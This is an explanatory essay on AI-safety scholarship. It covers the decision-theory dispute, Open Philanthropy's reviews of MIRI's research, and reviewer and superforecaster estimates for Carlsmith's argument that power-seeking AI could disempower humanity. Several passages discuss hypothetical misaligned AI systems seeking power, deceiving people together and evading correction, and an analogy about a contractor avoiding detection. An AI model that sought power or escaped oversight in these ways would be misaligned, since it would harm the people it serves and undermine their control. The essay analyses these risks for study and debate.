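MacAskill suspected that much of the dispute came from comparing things of different kinds. CDT and EDT are criteria for judging acts, while Yudkowsky and Soares mostly seemed to be asking which procedure an agent should run over a lifetime. He thought causal decision theorists could answer both questions by saying that defecting in a prisoner's dilemma is the right act, but that it is better to be the sort of person who cooperates, if others can tell what sort of person you are.

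The argument was still going on in June and July of 2026, when three more posts linked to MacAskill's critique. One, whose title calls FDT "not even wrong", stood at −13 points on LessWrong and 7 on the EA Forum, though votes may reflect a post's tone as much as its argument. Another built on the idea that the two sides are answering different questions, and proposed renaming the LessWrong approach "commitment theory". Decision theorists would still ask which act is rational in a given situation, while commitment theorists would ask what an agent should have bound herself to do beforehand. A person could then admire a refusal to pay a blackmailer as keeping a good commitment, without having to call it the rational choice at the time.

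Schwarz already agrees that an agent who learns of Newcomb's problem before the prediction should bind herself to one-box if she can, but in his view she will then be carrying out a plan when she one-boxes, and no longer deciding anything. His students may be closer to the rationalists. Many of the one-boxers in one of his undergraduate classes also came to favour one-boxing when both boxes are transparent, reasoning that being committed to it makes the million likely. So some people outside LessWrong don't find FDT's verdicts strange, and in surveys professional philosophers are divided over the original problem too.

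Accepting the proposal would require Yudkowsky and Soares to give up a claim, however, because they offered FDT as possibly the correct theory of rational choice, in direct competition with CDT. Demski also rejects a clean separation between the questions, because he thinks the best procedure should follow the best policy, and the best policy should pick the best acts. The technical problem would also remain in some cases. If an agent commits herself before the predictor examines her, her commitment causes the prediction, and ordinary causal reasoning is enough to show the commitment's value. But if the prediction came first, or if her twin reasons identically on the far side of the universe, her commitment has no effect on the prediction or the twin's choice. To say what it achieves, she still needs the account of counterpossibles that Schwarz asked for in his report.

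## Outside academics review MIRI's papers for a funder, 2016 to 2017

Schwarz's report is one referee's opinion of one manuscript. In 2016 Open Philanthropy organised a much larger assessment of MIRI's research while deciding how much money to give the institute. It asked eight academics and its own four technical advisers for reviews, and published most of what they wrote about the finished papers.

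The reviewers read work from MIRI's main research programme, Agent Foundations, an attempt to describe mathematically how an ideal agent should reason and decide. FDT is part of the same programme, but none of the reviewed work was about decision theory. Four of the five results were about assigning probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has proved or refuted. The fifth was about how a computer system can reason reliably about itself.

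### How the review worked

MIRI chose the five results from its previous eighteen months of work. Three were finished papers, one was a draft, and one was a new result that MIRI had not yet written up. Open Philanthropy had asked MIRI to favour work by newer staff, because it wanted to know what an additional hire would likely contribute.

Seven computer science professors and one graduate student served as external reviewers, but Open Philanthropy's count by paper adds up to only seven reviews, and Open Philanthropy does not explain the difference. It got two reviews for each of three papers but only one for the paper on self-reasoning, because it struggled to find anybody with the right background. No outsider reviewed the new result, which MIRI wanted to keep confidential at the time.

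The four technical advisers were Paul Christiano of UC Berkeley, Jacob Steinhardt of Stanford, Christopher Olah of Google Brain and Dario Amodei of OpenAI. Two of them read each written paper. Daniel Dewey, who ran Open Philanthropy's grants on AI risk, spent about 100 hours trying to understand MIRI's agenda and talked to its staff many times. He and Christiano also heard a presentation of the confidential result and reviewed it. At the end, Dewey, two colleagues and the advisers met for a day to compare impressions.

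*Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent MIRI Papers* (Soares 2016) reprints an email showing that Open Philanthropy wanted the professors to judge whether the arguments were reasonable, how new and difficult the results were, and whether they improved anyone's understanding of reasoning with limited time for deduction. Open Philanthropy left its advisers to judge whether such results would make AI safer.

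### Guessing at the digits of π

Nobody can calculate the 10¹⁰⁰th digit of π, so a sensible person would put the probability that it is a 7 at about one in ten. Standard probability theory does not allow this, because it assumes a reasoner who already knows everything that follows from her beliefs. The digit follows from the definition of π, so she must give the statement a probability of 0 or 1. MIRI's researchers call the problem of how to assign sensible probabilities in such cases "logical uncertainty".

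"Inductive Coherence", one of the reviewed papers, is about assigning probabilities that respect the logical relationships between statements. For example, if two statements cannot both be true, their probabilities should add up to no more than 1, even while nobody knows whether either is true. No computer program can calculate probabilities that obey all such rules for every statement of arithmetic. Scott Garrabrant and his three co-authors therefore describe a program that produces a series of estimates for each statement. As the series continues, the estimates settle on values that do obey the rules.

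The external reviews of this paper are in Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI’s Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016). One professor thought the theorems seemed correct but did not find them interesting. The running time is doubly exponential in *n*, so anyone who must decide soon has to use an early estimate, and the professor strongly suspected that there was no general method for finding out how close that estimate was to the final value. The other professor was "not extremely impressed", but said others might feel differently, and wanted to see natural examples in which the program gave sensible probabilities and earlier methods did not.

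Soares, then MIRI's executive director, agreed that the lack of examples was a weakness. He was less worried about speed, because MIRI was looking for an ideal theory, and even a hopelessly slow program was progress compared with existing ideal theories that no computer could run at all.

A companion paper, "Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays", is about learning from patterns to predict the results of a long series of computations, some of which take so long that their answers arrive much later or never. Garrabrant, Soares and Jessica Taylor describe a program that draws on a collection of prediction rules and eventually does as well as the best of them, provided that one of the rules always makes the best prediction possible from the answers so far.

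This paper got the worst reviews. One external reviewer found several gaps in the proof of the main theorem but suspected the authors could repair it with considerable effort. This reviewer estimated that an expert could reproduce the results in a couple of weeks and write up a correct argument in a month or two. The other reviewer thought any competent graduate student could derive the results in "a day or two". Soares conceded that the proof was "a bit lax" and agreed with nearly all of the second review. Taylor posted clarifications.

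The external reviewers could not all have been right. The one who found the gaps listed nine earlier works on learning from delayed answers and said that two of them already allowed for unlimited delays. The other knew of no previous work on unlimited delays. The first also asked why the authors had not used a standard method that gives more weight to rules with better records. Soares replied that the paper contains an example designed to make that method fail. Suppose a single flip of a fair coin decides all the answers in each batch of computations, the batches get longer and longer, and the answers arrive only when a batch is over. After a long batch of heads, the rule "always predict heads" has a better record than the correct rule, "predict 50%", and the standard method follows the lucky rule into the next batch. Even a well-informed specialist could miss the reason for an unusual approach,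 though the same reviewer had also complained, fairly, that the authors explained their set-up poorly.

### A program that checks its own replacement

The external review of "Proof-Producing Reflection for HOL", Benya Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar's paper on self-reasoning, was very different. The paper is about a program that may install a new version of itself only after checking a proof that the new version is acceptable. For the new version to have the same ability, the program must be able to trust proofs about proofs. Gödel's incompleteness theorems make this difficult, because a consistent and sufficiently strong logical system cannot prove its own consistency.

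Fallenstein and Kumar's answer is a tower of systems, each slightly weaker than the one above. A system's strength depends on how many enormous sets, called inaccessible cardinals, it assumes exist. A system that assumes *n* + 1 of them can trust any proof from a system that assumes *n*. A program that starts at level *n* could therefore approve an update, which could approve another, for *n* rounds. Fallenstein and Kumar implemented the tower in HOL, a logic that engineers and mathematicians use in proof-checking software.

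The external reviewer called the paper exceptionally well written and said it presented, as far as the reviewer knew, the first working tower of this kind in a general-purpose system. When Open Philanthropy asked how hard the results would be for somebody else to obtain, the reviewer guessed that about twenty people in the world had the background to begin such a project immediately. The reviewer's reservations were that the authors had not tried their method on an actual self-updating program and did not seem to have built a working proof checker inside HOL, which such a program would need.

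Open Philanthropy's advisers were much less excited. One called it the most impressive MIRI work they knew of, but rated it "less promising than usual" as safety research, because future AI systems would probably reason by rules of thumb rather than by proving theorems. Another also doubted that the problem would arise in practice, but thought the work about as promising as other AI safety proposals. Soares answered that nobody at MIRI wanted to build AI out of theorem provers. He said that logic was the best tool available for studying self-reference, and that a rule of thumb approximating a method that does not work probably won't work well either.

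### A poor verdict and half a million dollars

Open Philanthropy wrote in its summary that the reviewers found the work "technically nontrivial, but unimpressive", with the notable exception of the HOL paper, and had very mixed opinions of the draft. After discussing the papers with its advisers, it compared the total output to what an intelligent graduate student might produce in one to three years without a supervisor. The advisers thought a supervised student would have done substantially more.

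Open Philanthropy concluded that MIRI had made relatively limited progress on its agenda, and that the agenda had little potential to reduce the risks from advanced AI compared with other research the funder might support. It called the second conclusion particularly tentative, since some advisers saw significant value in versions of the approach. But the advisers strongly agreed that the work was especially unlikely to help if deep learning, the method behind today's leading AI systems, led to transformative AI within twenty years.

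Open Philanthropy had considered giving $1.5 million a year for two years, enough to hire four to six more researchers, but gave $500,000 for one year. That was still a lot of money for work that had failed to impress, and most of the reasons for it had nothing to do with the papers. Open Philanthropy credited MIRI with drawing early attention to the alignment problem and bringing people into the field, and it wanted to compensate MIRI's senior staff for the time they had spent on the review. It also thought its own judgement might be wrong, and that MIRI would find it harder than most to get money elsewhere. Open Philanthropy's staff felt they could have argued for any figure from nothing to $1.5 million a year, so the size of the grant is a poor measure of what anyone thought of the research.

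They also believed that MIRI's "idiosyncratic and undiplomatic" communication had often made mainstream AI researchers more dismissive of alignment, or afraid that working on it would associate them with MIRI. If so, academics had a reason to stay away regardless of the papers' quality.

### Problems that belong to no discipline

MIRI (2016) acknowledged that the reviews were "generally negative" and called the criticisms reasonable, but remained more confident than the reviewers that the papers were important steps. It attributed the difference partly to its choice of problems. Soares wrote that MIRI looked for questions that did not suit the established methods and subfields of computer science. He hoped that some deep problems might be awkward for academics to work on but not especially hard, and that a research nonprofit could pick this "low-hanging fruit on strange branches".

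Open Philanthropy partly agreed, and gave the lack of a matching academic subfield as one reason qualified reviewers were scarce. The reviews give this explanation some support. One professor compared "Inductive Coherence" to research from the 1960s on how a machine could learn a language from examples. Another compared it to research on the length of proofs, and an adviser compared it to the Go program AlphaGo's estimates of whether it would win a game. The HOL paper, by contrast, fitted an existing field. A theorem-proving conference had already published it, and Kumar was a major contributor to the HOL software. He knew what specialists expected, as did Levinstein, who brought academic training to the published defence of FDT.

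This explains why outsiders might undervalue good work, but it does not show that the work was good, because a weak paper can also fail to fit any one discipline. It does not excuse a gap in a proof or an unclear definition either, since a mathematician from any field could object to those.

Soares also argued that Open Philanthropy had split up a single result. He considered neither "Inductive Coherence" nor the paper on delays very compelling alone. "Inductive Coherence" showed how to respect logical relationships, and the paper on delays showed how to learn from observed patterns. Surprisingly, the simplest ways of doing each interfered with the other. Trying to combine them had led MIRI to logical induction, the confidential result that the external reviewers never saw.

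He had said before the review that he did not expect the papers to go down well. His odds for the external reviewers, which Soares gives in an appendix, look like this beside the reviews:

| Paper | Odds of "good" / "meh" / "bad" | What reviewers thought |
|---|---|---|
| Proof-Producing Reflection for HOL | 10% / 65% / 25% | very favourable (one external review) |
| Inductive Coherence | 20% / 60% / 20% | one uninterested, one lukewarm |
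| Asymptotic Convergence | 8% / 57% / 35% | both unfavourable |
| Optimal Predictors (draft) | 25% / 35% / 40% | very mixed; reviews unpublished |

The forecast was right about the general tone of the reviews but wrong on two points. He gave the HOL paper only a 10% chance of a good external review, which it received. He also wrote that he would be quite surprised if anyone called the result on delays incorrect, but a reviewer found holes in its proof.

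Open Philanthropy reports that MIRI expected reviewers to be unimpressed, whether or not MIRI had made progress, unless they discussed the work for far longer than they had time for. Yudkowsky gave a reason in an email before the reviews. He expected the ideas that eventually make AI safe to be very simple at their core, so that a reviewer who had not struggled with the problem for years would think they could have come up with them. On this view, it matters little whether a graduate student could prove the theorem in two days. But reviewers are also left with few ways to show that the research is going badly, which affects how much anyone should infer from a verdict that MIRI predicted.

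### Was the verdict fair?

Readers on the EA Forum argued about the review that autumn and winter. Soares said the proof in the paper on delays had taken less than a week. He thought the impressive step came earlier, when Garrabrant noticed that existing theories of ideal reasoning lacked two abilities and that the obvious ways to add them conflicted. Reviewers had judged how hard it was to get from the question to the theorem, but most of the achievement was in finding the question.

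A donor who had talked with MIRI researchers for about three years thought the comparison with an unsupervised student "bemusingly unfair" for a similar reason. He valued MIRI for stating vague problems precisely, after which they might be easy to solve. He found it plausible that only some of the most talented of Oxford's doctoral students in mathematics would match MIRI's output. He also expected anyone founding a field to work more slowly than a student filling in the details of an old one.

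Steinhardt, one of the advisers, answered that he and other reviewers cared a great deal about this kind of theory-building. He pointed to the external reviews, in which the professor who disliked "Inductive Coherence" had asked why its conditions were the right ones for a reasoner with limited resources, and complained that the authors did not seem to be thinking about this. That objection was to how MIRI had framed the problem, not to how hard the proofs were. The donor accepted the point and said he hadn't quite done his homework. They still disagreed about how to treat work whose value its authors could not clearly explain. The donor was inclined to give MIRI the benefit of the doubt, partly because its staff had once taken over a year to convince him that decision theory mattered to AI safety, and he now thought they were right. Open Philanthropy was more sceptical.

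A harsher critic agreed that the comparison with a student seemed unfair, but did not agree that MIRI had been misunderstood. He found it hard to imagine a fairer hearing, given Dewey's hundred hours, the outside experts, and Dewey and Christiano's previous work with MIRI. If MIRI could not explain itself to Dewey, he wrote, MIRI looked more like "a mystical tradition than a research group". Soares took some of the blame. Dewey had written down his understanding halfway through the process, revealing many misunderstandings that Soares thought he should have caught. The critic bet Carl Shulman $1,000 at even odds that Open Philanthropy's next review would not be more favourable to MIRI's research.

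### Insiders who were not lenient

Open Philanthropy had several ties to MIRI of the kind that could make a reviewer too kind. Both were connected to effective altruism, and Open Philanthropy listed MIRI's agreement with its values as a point in favour of the grant. MIRI's staff read the explanation of the decision before publication. A former MIRI executive worked at Open Philanthropy, although he took no part in the decision.

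Of the advisers, Christiano was closest to the researchers under review. He had written a 2015 paper with two of them, Fallenstein and Taylor, and he tended to be the most optimistic adviser about MIRI's work. Open Philanthropy noted that he had also thought about the relevant topics for the longest, and suggested that he might see more in the work because he understood the problem better. Friendship or shared assumptions would produce the same pattern, and with only one such adviser, Open Philanthropy could not separate these explanations.

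The request for recent papers limited Christiano's conflict of interest, but it may have excluded some of MIRI's better material. Soares had also submitted "A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem", a paper on how agents can learn to predict one another. It built on the ideas in Christiano's joint paper, and Soares gave it at least a 40% chance of a good external review. Open Philanthropy left it out because, according to Soares, it did not meet other criteria, which he did not specify.

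Despite these ties, the most damaging conclusion came from insiders. The professors mostly judged the mathematics, while the advisers and Open Philanthropy's own staff, who took the dangers of advanced AI seriously, doubted that the agenda would do much about them.

However, the advisers were not neutral. MIRI pointed out that all four had just co-written "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", which set out a different research agenda, much closer to ordinary machine learning. People who have chosen one approach to a problem have usually already decided that the others are less promising. The advisers also influenced one another, so their agreement is weaker evidence than four separate opinions would be. One wrote of agreeing with Christiano's view of self-reasoning, and another revised part of a review after talking to the other reviewers.

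### Logical induction and the second grant

Garrabrant and four co-authors released "Logical Induction" in September 2016. They treat probabilities as prices in an imaginary market. A share in a mathematical statement pays $1 if the statement is true, so a price of 10 cents stands for a probability of 10%. Traders, which are programs of limited speed, buy and sell shares while a slow but reliable process proves one theorem after another. The prices count as a logical inductor if no trader can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited loss.

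This one condition gives both results that the two earlier papers had achieved separately. If the distant digits of π look random to every fast program, the price of "this digit is a 7" must approach 10 cents, because otherwise a trader could profit forever by betting on the long-run frequency. If two statements provably cannot both be true, their combined price cannot stay above $1, because a trader would profit by selling both. "Logical Induction" proves that a program can set such prices, although the program is far too slow to use.

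In 2017 Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $3.75 million over three years ($1.25 million a year) and said it was now aiming to cover about half of MIRI's budget. Shulman won his bet, and his winnings went to MIRI. Open Philanthropy changed its position largely because of one very positive review of logical induction by a machine learning researcher. It was also less worried that a large grant would look like an endorsement of MIRI's approach, because it had by then made several other grants in the field. Taken together, its advisers' opinions still left it sceptical of the research, but it now thought there was a much stronger case that the work had some chance of being extremely valuable.

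Open Philanthropy described the reviewer as interested in AI safety and said that at least one of its close advisers, and the machine learning community in general, considered them outstanding. Their interest in AI safety and their reputation in machine learning suggest someone able to judge both the mathematics and its purpose, which few of the 2016 reviewers could have claimed. The description doesn't address the reviewer's independence. The adviser may or may not have known them personally, and a researcher interested in AI safety could have taken MIRI's money, collaborated with its staff, or never met them.

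Outsiders cannot find out. When a reader wrote to Open Philanthropy, it replied that it had no permission to share the reviewer's name or reasoning. She complained on the EA Forum that a funder proud of its openness had explained a grant more than seven times the size of the first in far less detail, and that it should have used a panel instead of a single expert. The complaint about detail is fair. In 2016 anybody could check a professor's objection against the paper without knowing who the professor was, but in 2017 the public learned only that someone well qualified was enthusiastic. Open Philanthropy also said that it had previously found nobody comparable who was as excited, so the reviewer is better seen as one enthusiast found through a search than as a typical specialist.

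The same reader correctly noted that no journal had published "Logical Induction", but she was wrong to claim that MIRI had published nothing at a prestigious AI conference since 2015. Two of its papers had appeared at the Conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence in 2016. A shortened version of "Logical Induction" appeared in 2017 at Theoretical Aspects of Rationality and Knowledge, a peer-reviewed conference for computer scientists, economists and philosophers. The result had also attracted discussion on two well-known mathematics and computer science blogs. When the critic from the Forum dismissed this as praise from MIRI's own circle, Soares replied that one of the bloggers had been an unpaid intern at MIRI in 2013, but that MIRI had never worked with the other, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson.

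Dewey was still unconvinced in 2017. He thought there was around a 10% chance that research of this kind would be very helpful, given everything else people might work on. He knew of no case in which such a complete mathematical description of ideal reasoning had helped anyone design or repair a real AI system. He also thought that if the approach were very promising, more AI researchers would have taken it up by then.

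### What nobody asked a philosopher

All the external reviewers were computer scientists. That was reasonable for theorems about learning algorithms and proof checkers, but philosophers of probability have their own literature on logical uncertainty, which covers what a rational person should believe about logical truths she has not worked out. A philosopher might have pressed further on whether the conditions in "Inductive Coherence" describe good reasoning. Open Philanthropy reviewed none of MIRI's work on decision theory, so its verdict is not a second opinion on FDT alongside Schwarz's.

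Dewey talked to a very small number of philosophers who had seriously evaluated MIRI's decision theory work. Mostly because of those conversations, he was "pretty sure" that it was a very significant step forward for philosophical decision theory. He attributed its lack of support among professional philosophers to social dynamics and poor communication, yet he took computer scientists' lack of interest in the rest of MIRI's agenda as a sign that it was less promising. He treated the two differently because the 2016 reviewers had mostly described the papers' questions and conclusions accurately, so he doubted that they had failed to understand them, whereas he knew of no good objections to the decision theory. But Schwarz had also described FDT carefully before rejecting it, and the philosophers who persuaded Dewey did so in private, so nobody else can examine their reasons.

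## Insiders and outsiders judging the same arguments about AI risk

When Open Philanthropy reviewed MIRI's papers in 2016, it asked professors about the mathematics and its own advisers about AI safety, so the two groups' verdicts are hard to compare. In 2021 it began a better comparison by sending a draft report on AI risk to readers inside and outside the alignment community. They all received the same questionnaire, which asked for a probability for each step of the argument.

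Joe Carlsmith, who wrote the *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* (2021), was an analyst at the funder Open Philanthropy and had a doctorate in philosophy from Oxford. When he posted the report online, he said it gave his personal views and not his employer's, but Open Philanthropy chose the reviewers.

### An argument in six steps

Carlsmith asks how likely AI systems are to take power from humanity by 2070 and so cause an existential catastrophe, roughly an event that destroys most of the value the future could have had. He focuses on systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power today, such as scientific research, military strategy or persuasion. These systems also make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives, and they model the world accurately enough to represent what they would gain from having power over people. He calls them APS systems,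 for advanced, planning and strategically aware.

Carlsmith sets out six premises in the later version of the report, *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022). He estimated the percentages in 2021, assuming for each premise that all the earlier ones are true.

1. Timelines: by 2070 it will be possible and affordable to build APS systems (65%).
2. Incentives: people will have strong incentives to build them (80%).
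3. Alignment difficulty: it will be much harder to build APS systems that don't seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that do but still look attractive to use (40%).
4. High-impact failures: some of the systems people deploy will seek power and do more than a trillion dollars of damage (65%).
5. Disempowerment: the failures will grow until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power (40%).
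6. Catastrophe: this loss of power will be an existential catastrophe (95%).

The probability that all six are true is the product of these figures:

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.051

So Carlsmith's estimate was about 5%. By May 2022 he had raised it to more than 10%.

### Twelve public reviews

Open Philanthropy published twelve reviews, many with Carlsmith's replies. An academic economist wrote another but did not want it made public. The table gives the reviewers' overall estimates and their figures for three of the premises.

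| Reviewer | Background around that time | Timelines | Alignment difficulty | Disempowerment | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nate Soares | head of MIRI | 85% | 95% | – | over 77% |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | AI safety researcher | 77% | 75% | 95% | 65% |
| Eli Lifland | forecaster in the EA community | 65% | 75% | 80% | 30% |
| Ben Levinstein | academic philosopher, co-author with Soares | 75% | 65% | 50% | 12% |
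| Neel Nanda | AI safety researcher | 65% | 70% | 64% | 9% |
| Christian Tarsney | philosopher, Global Priorities Institute, Oxford | 55% | 50% | 50% | 3.5% |
| David Wallace | philosopher of physics, University of Pittsburgh | 10% | 30% | 75% | 2% |
| Anonymous | software engineer on an AI research team | 90% | 80% | 90% | 2% |
| Leopold Aschenbrenner | researcher on economic growth with EA ties | 25% | 40% | 20% | 0.5% |
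| Ben Garfinkel | AI governance researcher, Oxford | 30% | 15% | 30% | 0.4% |
| Anonymous | academic computer scientist | over 99% | – | far below 1% | under 0.001% |
| David Thorstad | philosopher, Global Priorities Institute, Oxford | 75% | 0.1% | 0.5% | 0.00002% |

Six of the reviewers worked on AI safety or governance or had other close ties to effective altruism, and their median estimate was about 20%. The median for the four academic philosophers was just under 3%. Affiliation therefore predicts the estimates to some extent, but knowing only that a reviewer was an insider gives almost no idea of what that reviewer's estimate was. The six insiders' estimates ranged from 0.4% to over 77%, and the two lowest, from Garfinkel and Aschenbrenner, were below those of three of the four philosophers.

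The philosophers were not complete outsiders, either. Levinstein had written a paper with Soares, and Tarsney and Thorstad worked at an institute that Open Philanthropy had funded. Thorstad gave the lowest estimate of all, so if sharing a funder with Carlsmith put pressure on him to be generous, it had no visible effect.

These reviewers are also a poor sample of their professions. Open Philanthropy chose whom to ask and has not said how many people refused. A philosopher who thinks the subject is silly would probably refuse to read a long report about it and answer several pages of questions. Reviewers also knew that Carlsmith would normally see their answers, although they could send private comments to one of his colleagues. We therefore cannot learn from the reviews what philosophers in general think of the argument, but they are much better evidence of where its careful readers disagree.

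### Where the estimates come apart

Reviewers can reach similar totals for very different reasons. Most of the doubt behind Wallace's 2% was about whether anyone could build APS systems by 2070, rather than about the dangers of AI. If somebody can, his other figures imply about a 17% chance of disempowerment, though he didn't answer the question about whether that would be a catastrophe. Carlsmith's figures on the same assumption imply an 8% chance of catastrophe. Someone who expects powerful AI sooner than Wallace did could accept everything else he wrote and end up more worried than Carlsmith.

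The anonymous engineer also estimated 2%, but thought APS systems were very likely and alignment was very hard. This reviewer expected people to notice small accidents and fix the problem, so gave high-impact failures only a 10% chance. With Carlsmith's 65% for that premise, the engineer's total would be 15%.

Thorstad's overall risk estimate is more than 200,000 times smaller than Carlsmith's. Nearly all of the gap comes from two premises, alignment difficulty and disempowerment. Replacing his figures for those premises with Carlsmith's raises his estimate to 0.7%.

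The insiders disagreed most about whether people would correct their mistakes in time. In *Alignment report reviewer questions*, Aschenbrenner (2021) expected correction to be relatively easy unless AI capabilities grew explosively or many systems deceived people together for a long time. He expected rival actors, better cybersecurity and other AIs to keep a misaligned system in check. He also thought systems that escaped correction would probably have only slightly wrong values, which might even be better than ours. Kokotajlo thought much of this optimism depended on "warning shots", accidents bad enough to alarm people but small enough to survive, and he saw many ways they might not happen. Soares believed people would respond badly even if they did happen. The three had heard most of the same arguments, but their risk estimates differed by a factor of more than a hundred.

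### Whether multiplying makes the answer too low

Soares also objected to the method, because if someone divides an event into many steps and hesitates to call any of them very likely, the product will be small whatever the event is. A cautious forecaster who gives 80% to each of six steps gets a product of 0.8⁶, or 26%. The same forecaster could instead list six things that all have to go right for humanity to survive, give each of them 80%, and conclude that there is a 74% chance of catastrophe. Soares thought the second list was closer to the truth. Lifland had a similar worry and wanted Carlsmith to ask how we might reach a safe situation, as well as how we might avoid disaster.

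The reviews offer some support for this. Kokotajlo's premises multiply to 44%, but he gave 65% as his overall view. Garfinkel was surprised that his own came to only 0.4%. He would have predicted closer to a couple of percent, and he was open to the idea that the format had lowered his answer. The higher figures aren't necessarily correct, since direct guesses can also be wrong. But when one reviewer's total is a few times another's, the difference may come as much from how they calculated it as from what they believe.

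### What the philosophers objected to

Wallace suspected that anyone who learned how to build APS systems would also learn a good deal about their goals. If he is right, Carlsmith's feared situation, in which engineers can make a very capable planner but have little idea what its goals are, is less likely than it sounds. Wallace also doubted that engineers would teach such systems their goals through anything as crude as training data.

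Levinstein wanted more discussion of the balance of power between aligned and misaligned AIs, and of the possibility that people would hand over power voluntarily. He pointed out that humans might have advantages other than intelligence. He also pointed out that humans are not especially power-seeking, which is awkward for an argument that intelligent planners can be expected to seek power.

Tarsney was somewhat more optimistic than Carlsmith about avoiding high-impact failures. He also questioned the last premise, that losing power to AI systems would be a catastrophe. It might turn out that we should have given them that power, in which case the loss would not obviously be catastrophic. Even so, he gave this premise, the one that depends most on ethics, 80%. Levinstein gave it 90% and Thorstad 98%, so the philosophers mostly agreed with Carlsmith on it.

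Thorstad asked Carlsmith to be clearer about what counts as planning and strategic awareness, and doubted that any loss of power would be permanent. His main complaint was that Carlsmith gave too little positive argument for "instrumental convergence", the idea that agents with very different goals will tend to pursue the same means, such as survival, money and power, because these are useful for almost any goal.

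### A gap that insiders and outsiders both found

Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, distinguishes the claim that power would help an agent achieve its goals from the claim that the agent will actually try to get that power. The first claim is true of nearly every agent, and Thorstad's examples have included toddlers and toads. A toddler who ruled the world could more easily get what it wants, but toddlers don't try to rule the world. Thorstad thinks Carlsmith mostly argued for the first claim when he needed a very strong form of the second, that the agent will try to get enough power to disempower everyone.

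Dmitri Gallow, another academic philosopher, reached a similar conclusion through decision theory. He says that being a billionaire would help him do many things, but he isn't trying to become one because the money isn't worth the effort to him and he would probably fail. In *Instrumental Convergence?* (2023), he supposes that an agent's desires are chosen at random and asks which choices would then be more likely to be rational. He finds some bias towards keeping one's present desires, leaving less to chance and having more options later, but not towards the other items on the usual list. He thinks this only weakly supports the prediction of catastrophe. Gallow wrote the draft on a fellowship from the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that works to reduce risks from AI, so his funding also came from people inclined to disagree with him.

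A reader later accused Carlsmith of leaving the costs and benefits of a takeover out of his report, and said that outside academics had been right about this for years. Carlsmith answered that he had discussed them. He had compared an AI system to Bob, a contractor who wants money for himself. Bob's client pays him, keeps him away from the company bank account, and relies on the law to discourage theft, so Bob's selfishness does little harm. But these precautions work less well if Bob is brilliant at hacking or avoiding detection. The reader then apologised and withdrew the accusation.

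In the same reply, Carlsmith conceded that his discussion of instrumental convergence was "one of the weakest parts" of the report. He had argued that a misaligned system would seek power in some possible situations, but his conclusion requires it to do so in situations it will actually face. For systems that could not take over easily, he no longer thought there was a very clean argument, only a list of difficulties that become more worrying as takeover becomes easier. He still defended the basic idea, writing that few people try to build a billion-dollar company, but most would cross the street to pick up a cheque for a billion dollars.

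This is the clearest case in the reviews of a fault in the reasoning rather than a different guess about the future. Garfinkel had raised a version of it in 2021, before outsiders did. In his answers to Open Philanthropy's *Alignment report reviewer questions*, he said he found the discussion of instrumental convergence the least convincing part. He thought this might be because he was wary of talking about an AI's "objectives" at all. Carlsmith later named Garfinkel's review as an early example of the criticism.

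Garfinkel had read earlier drafts and talked to Carlsmith about the argument, which made him less independent but probably a better critic. He noticed, for instance, that Carlsmith wrote as though a single AI system might do all of engineering, whereas thousands of people and many pieces of software built the International Space Station. If AI does such work through a large network of separate parts, the danger may lie in how the parts interact, and comparisons with institutions may be more useful than comparisons with human psychology. Carlsmith called part of this important, and agreed that treating Google as a very large person would often lead to wrong predictions about its behaviour.

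The academics' contribution was persistence. Garfinkel made his objection in one answer to a questionnaire, while Thorstad kept developing his for years. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) reviews the leading defences of the instrumental convergence thesis and argues that none establishes a version strong enough to support the argument for catastrophe.

### Superforecasters review the report

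Superforecasters are people with an unusually good record of predicting events over a year or two. The forecasting company Good Judgment asked 21 of them to review Carlsmith's report with nearly the same questionnaire. The FTX Future Fund, an EA grant-maker, started the project in 2022, and Open Philanthropy paid for it after FTX collapsed. The superforecasters worked alone, then challenged each other's views on a shared platform and revised their estimates. Carlsmith gives the results in *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (2023).

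| Premise | Carlsmith, 2021 | Superforecasters, May 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Timelines | 65% | 80% |
| Incentives | 80% | 90% |
| Alignment difficulty | 40% | 58% |
| High-impact failures | 65% | 25% |
| Disempowerment | 40% | 5% |
| Catastrophe | 95% | 40% |
| Overall | 5% | 1% |

The superforecasters were more pessimistic than Carlsmith about the first half of the argument. Their estimates for the first three premises multiply to 42%, and his to 21%. They were far more optimistic about the second half, where their estimates multiply to 0.5% and his to 25%. They seem to have accepted that people will probably build hard-to-align systems, but not that those systems would get out of control. Their estimates for all the premises multiply to 0.2%, a fifth of the overall figure they gave. Kokotajlo's and Garfinkel's answers have the same kind of mismatch.

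Carlsmith lowered his estimate slightly. The forecasters' written arguments had not moved him, and he was unsure how far to trust forecasters on a question decades away. He thought the last premise was largely philosophical and saw no reason to defer to them on it. But he reasoned that he would have become more worried if their numbers had been higher than his, so to be consistent he should become less worried when they were lower. He also admitted that a good forecaster's skill may lie in weighing familiar considerations, which may not show in a written review. An author who changes his mind only when he sees a new argument would miss that kind of evidence.

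### A tournament that was meant to produce agreement

The Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit, had already run a larger comparison, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, from June to October 2022. Its 169 forecasters were roughly half superforecasters and half experts on AI, nuclear war, pandemics and other dangers. The institute reports 80 superforecasters and 89 experts in one place, but the reverse in a post with Bridget Williams. About four in ten of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with about one in ten of the superforecasters, so the experts were closer to that community as well as better informed.

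Participants first made forecasts alone, then in teams from their own group, then in mixed teams, and finally after reading another team's reasoning. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, the organisers rewarded both accurate predictions and explanations that made other people's predictions more accurate, because they could not pay forecasters in 2022 for being right about 2100.

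*The Extinction Tournament* (2023), a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, reports that experts and superforecasters continued to disagree in most areas of risk, despite the hope that the experts' knowledge and the superforecasters' skill would bring their estimates closer. At the end of the tournament, the median superforecaster put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 0.38%, and the median AI expert put it at 3%.

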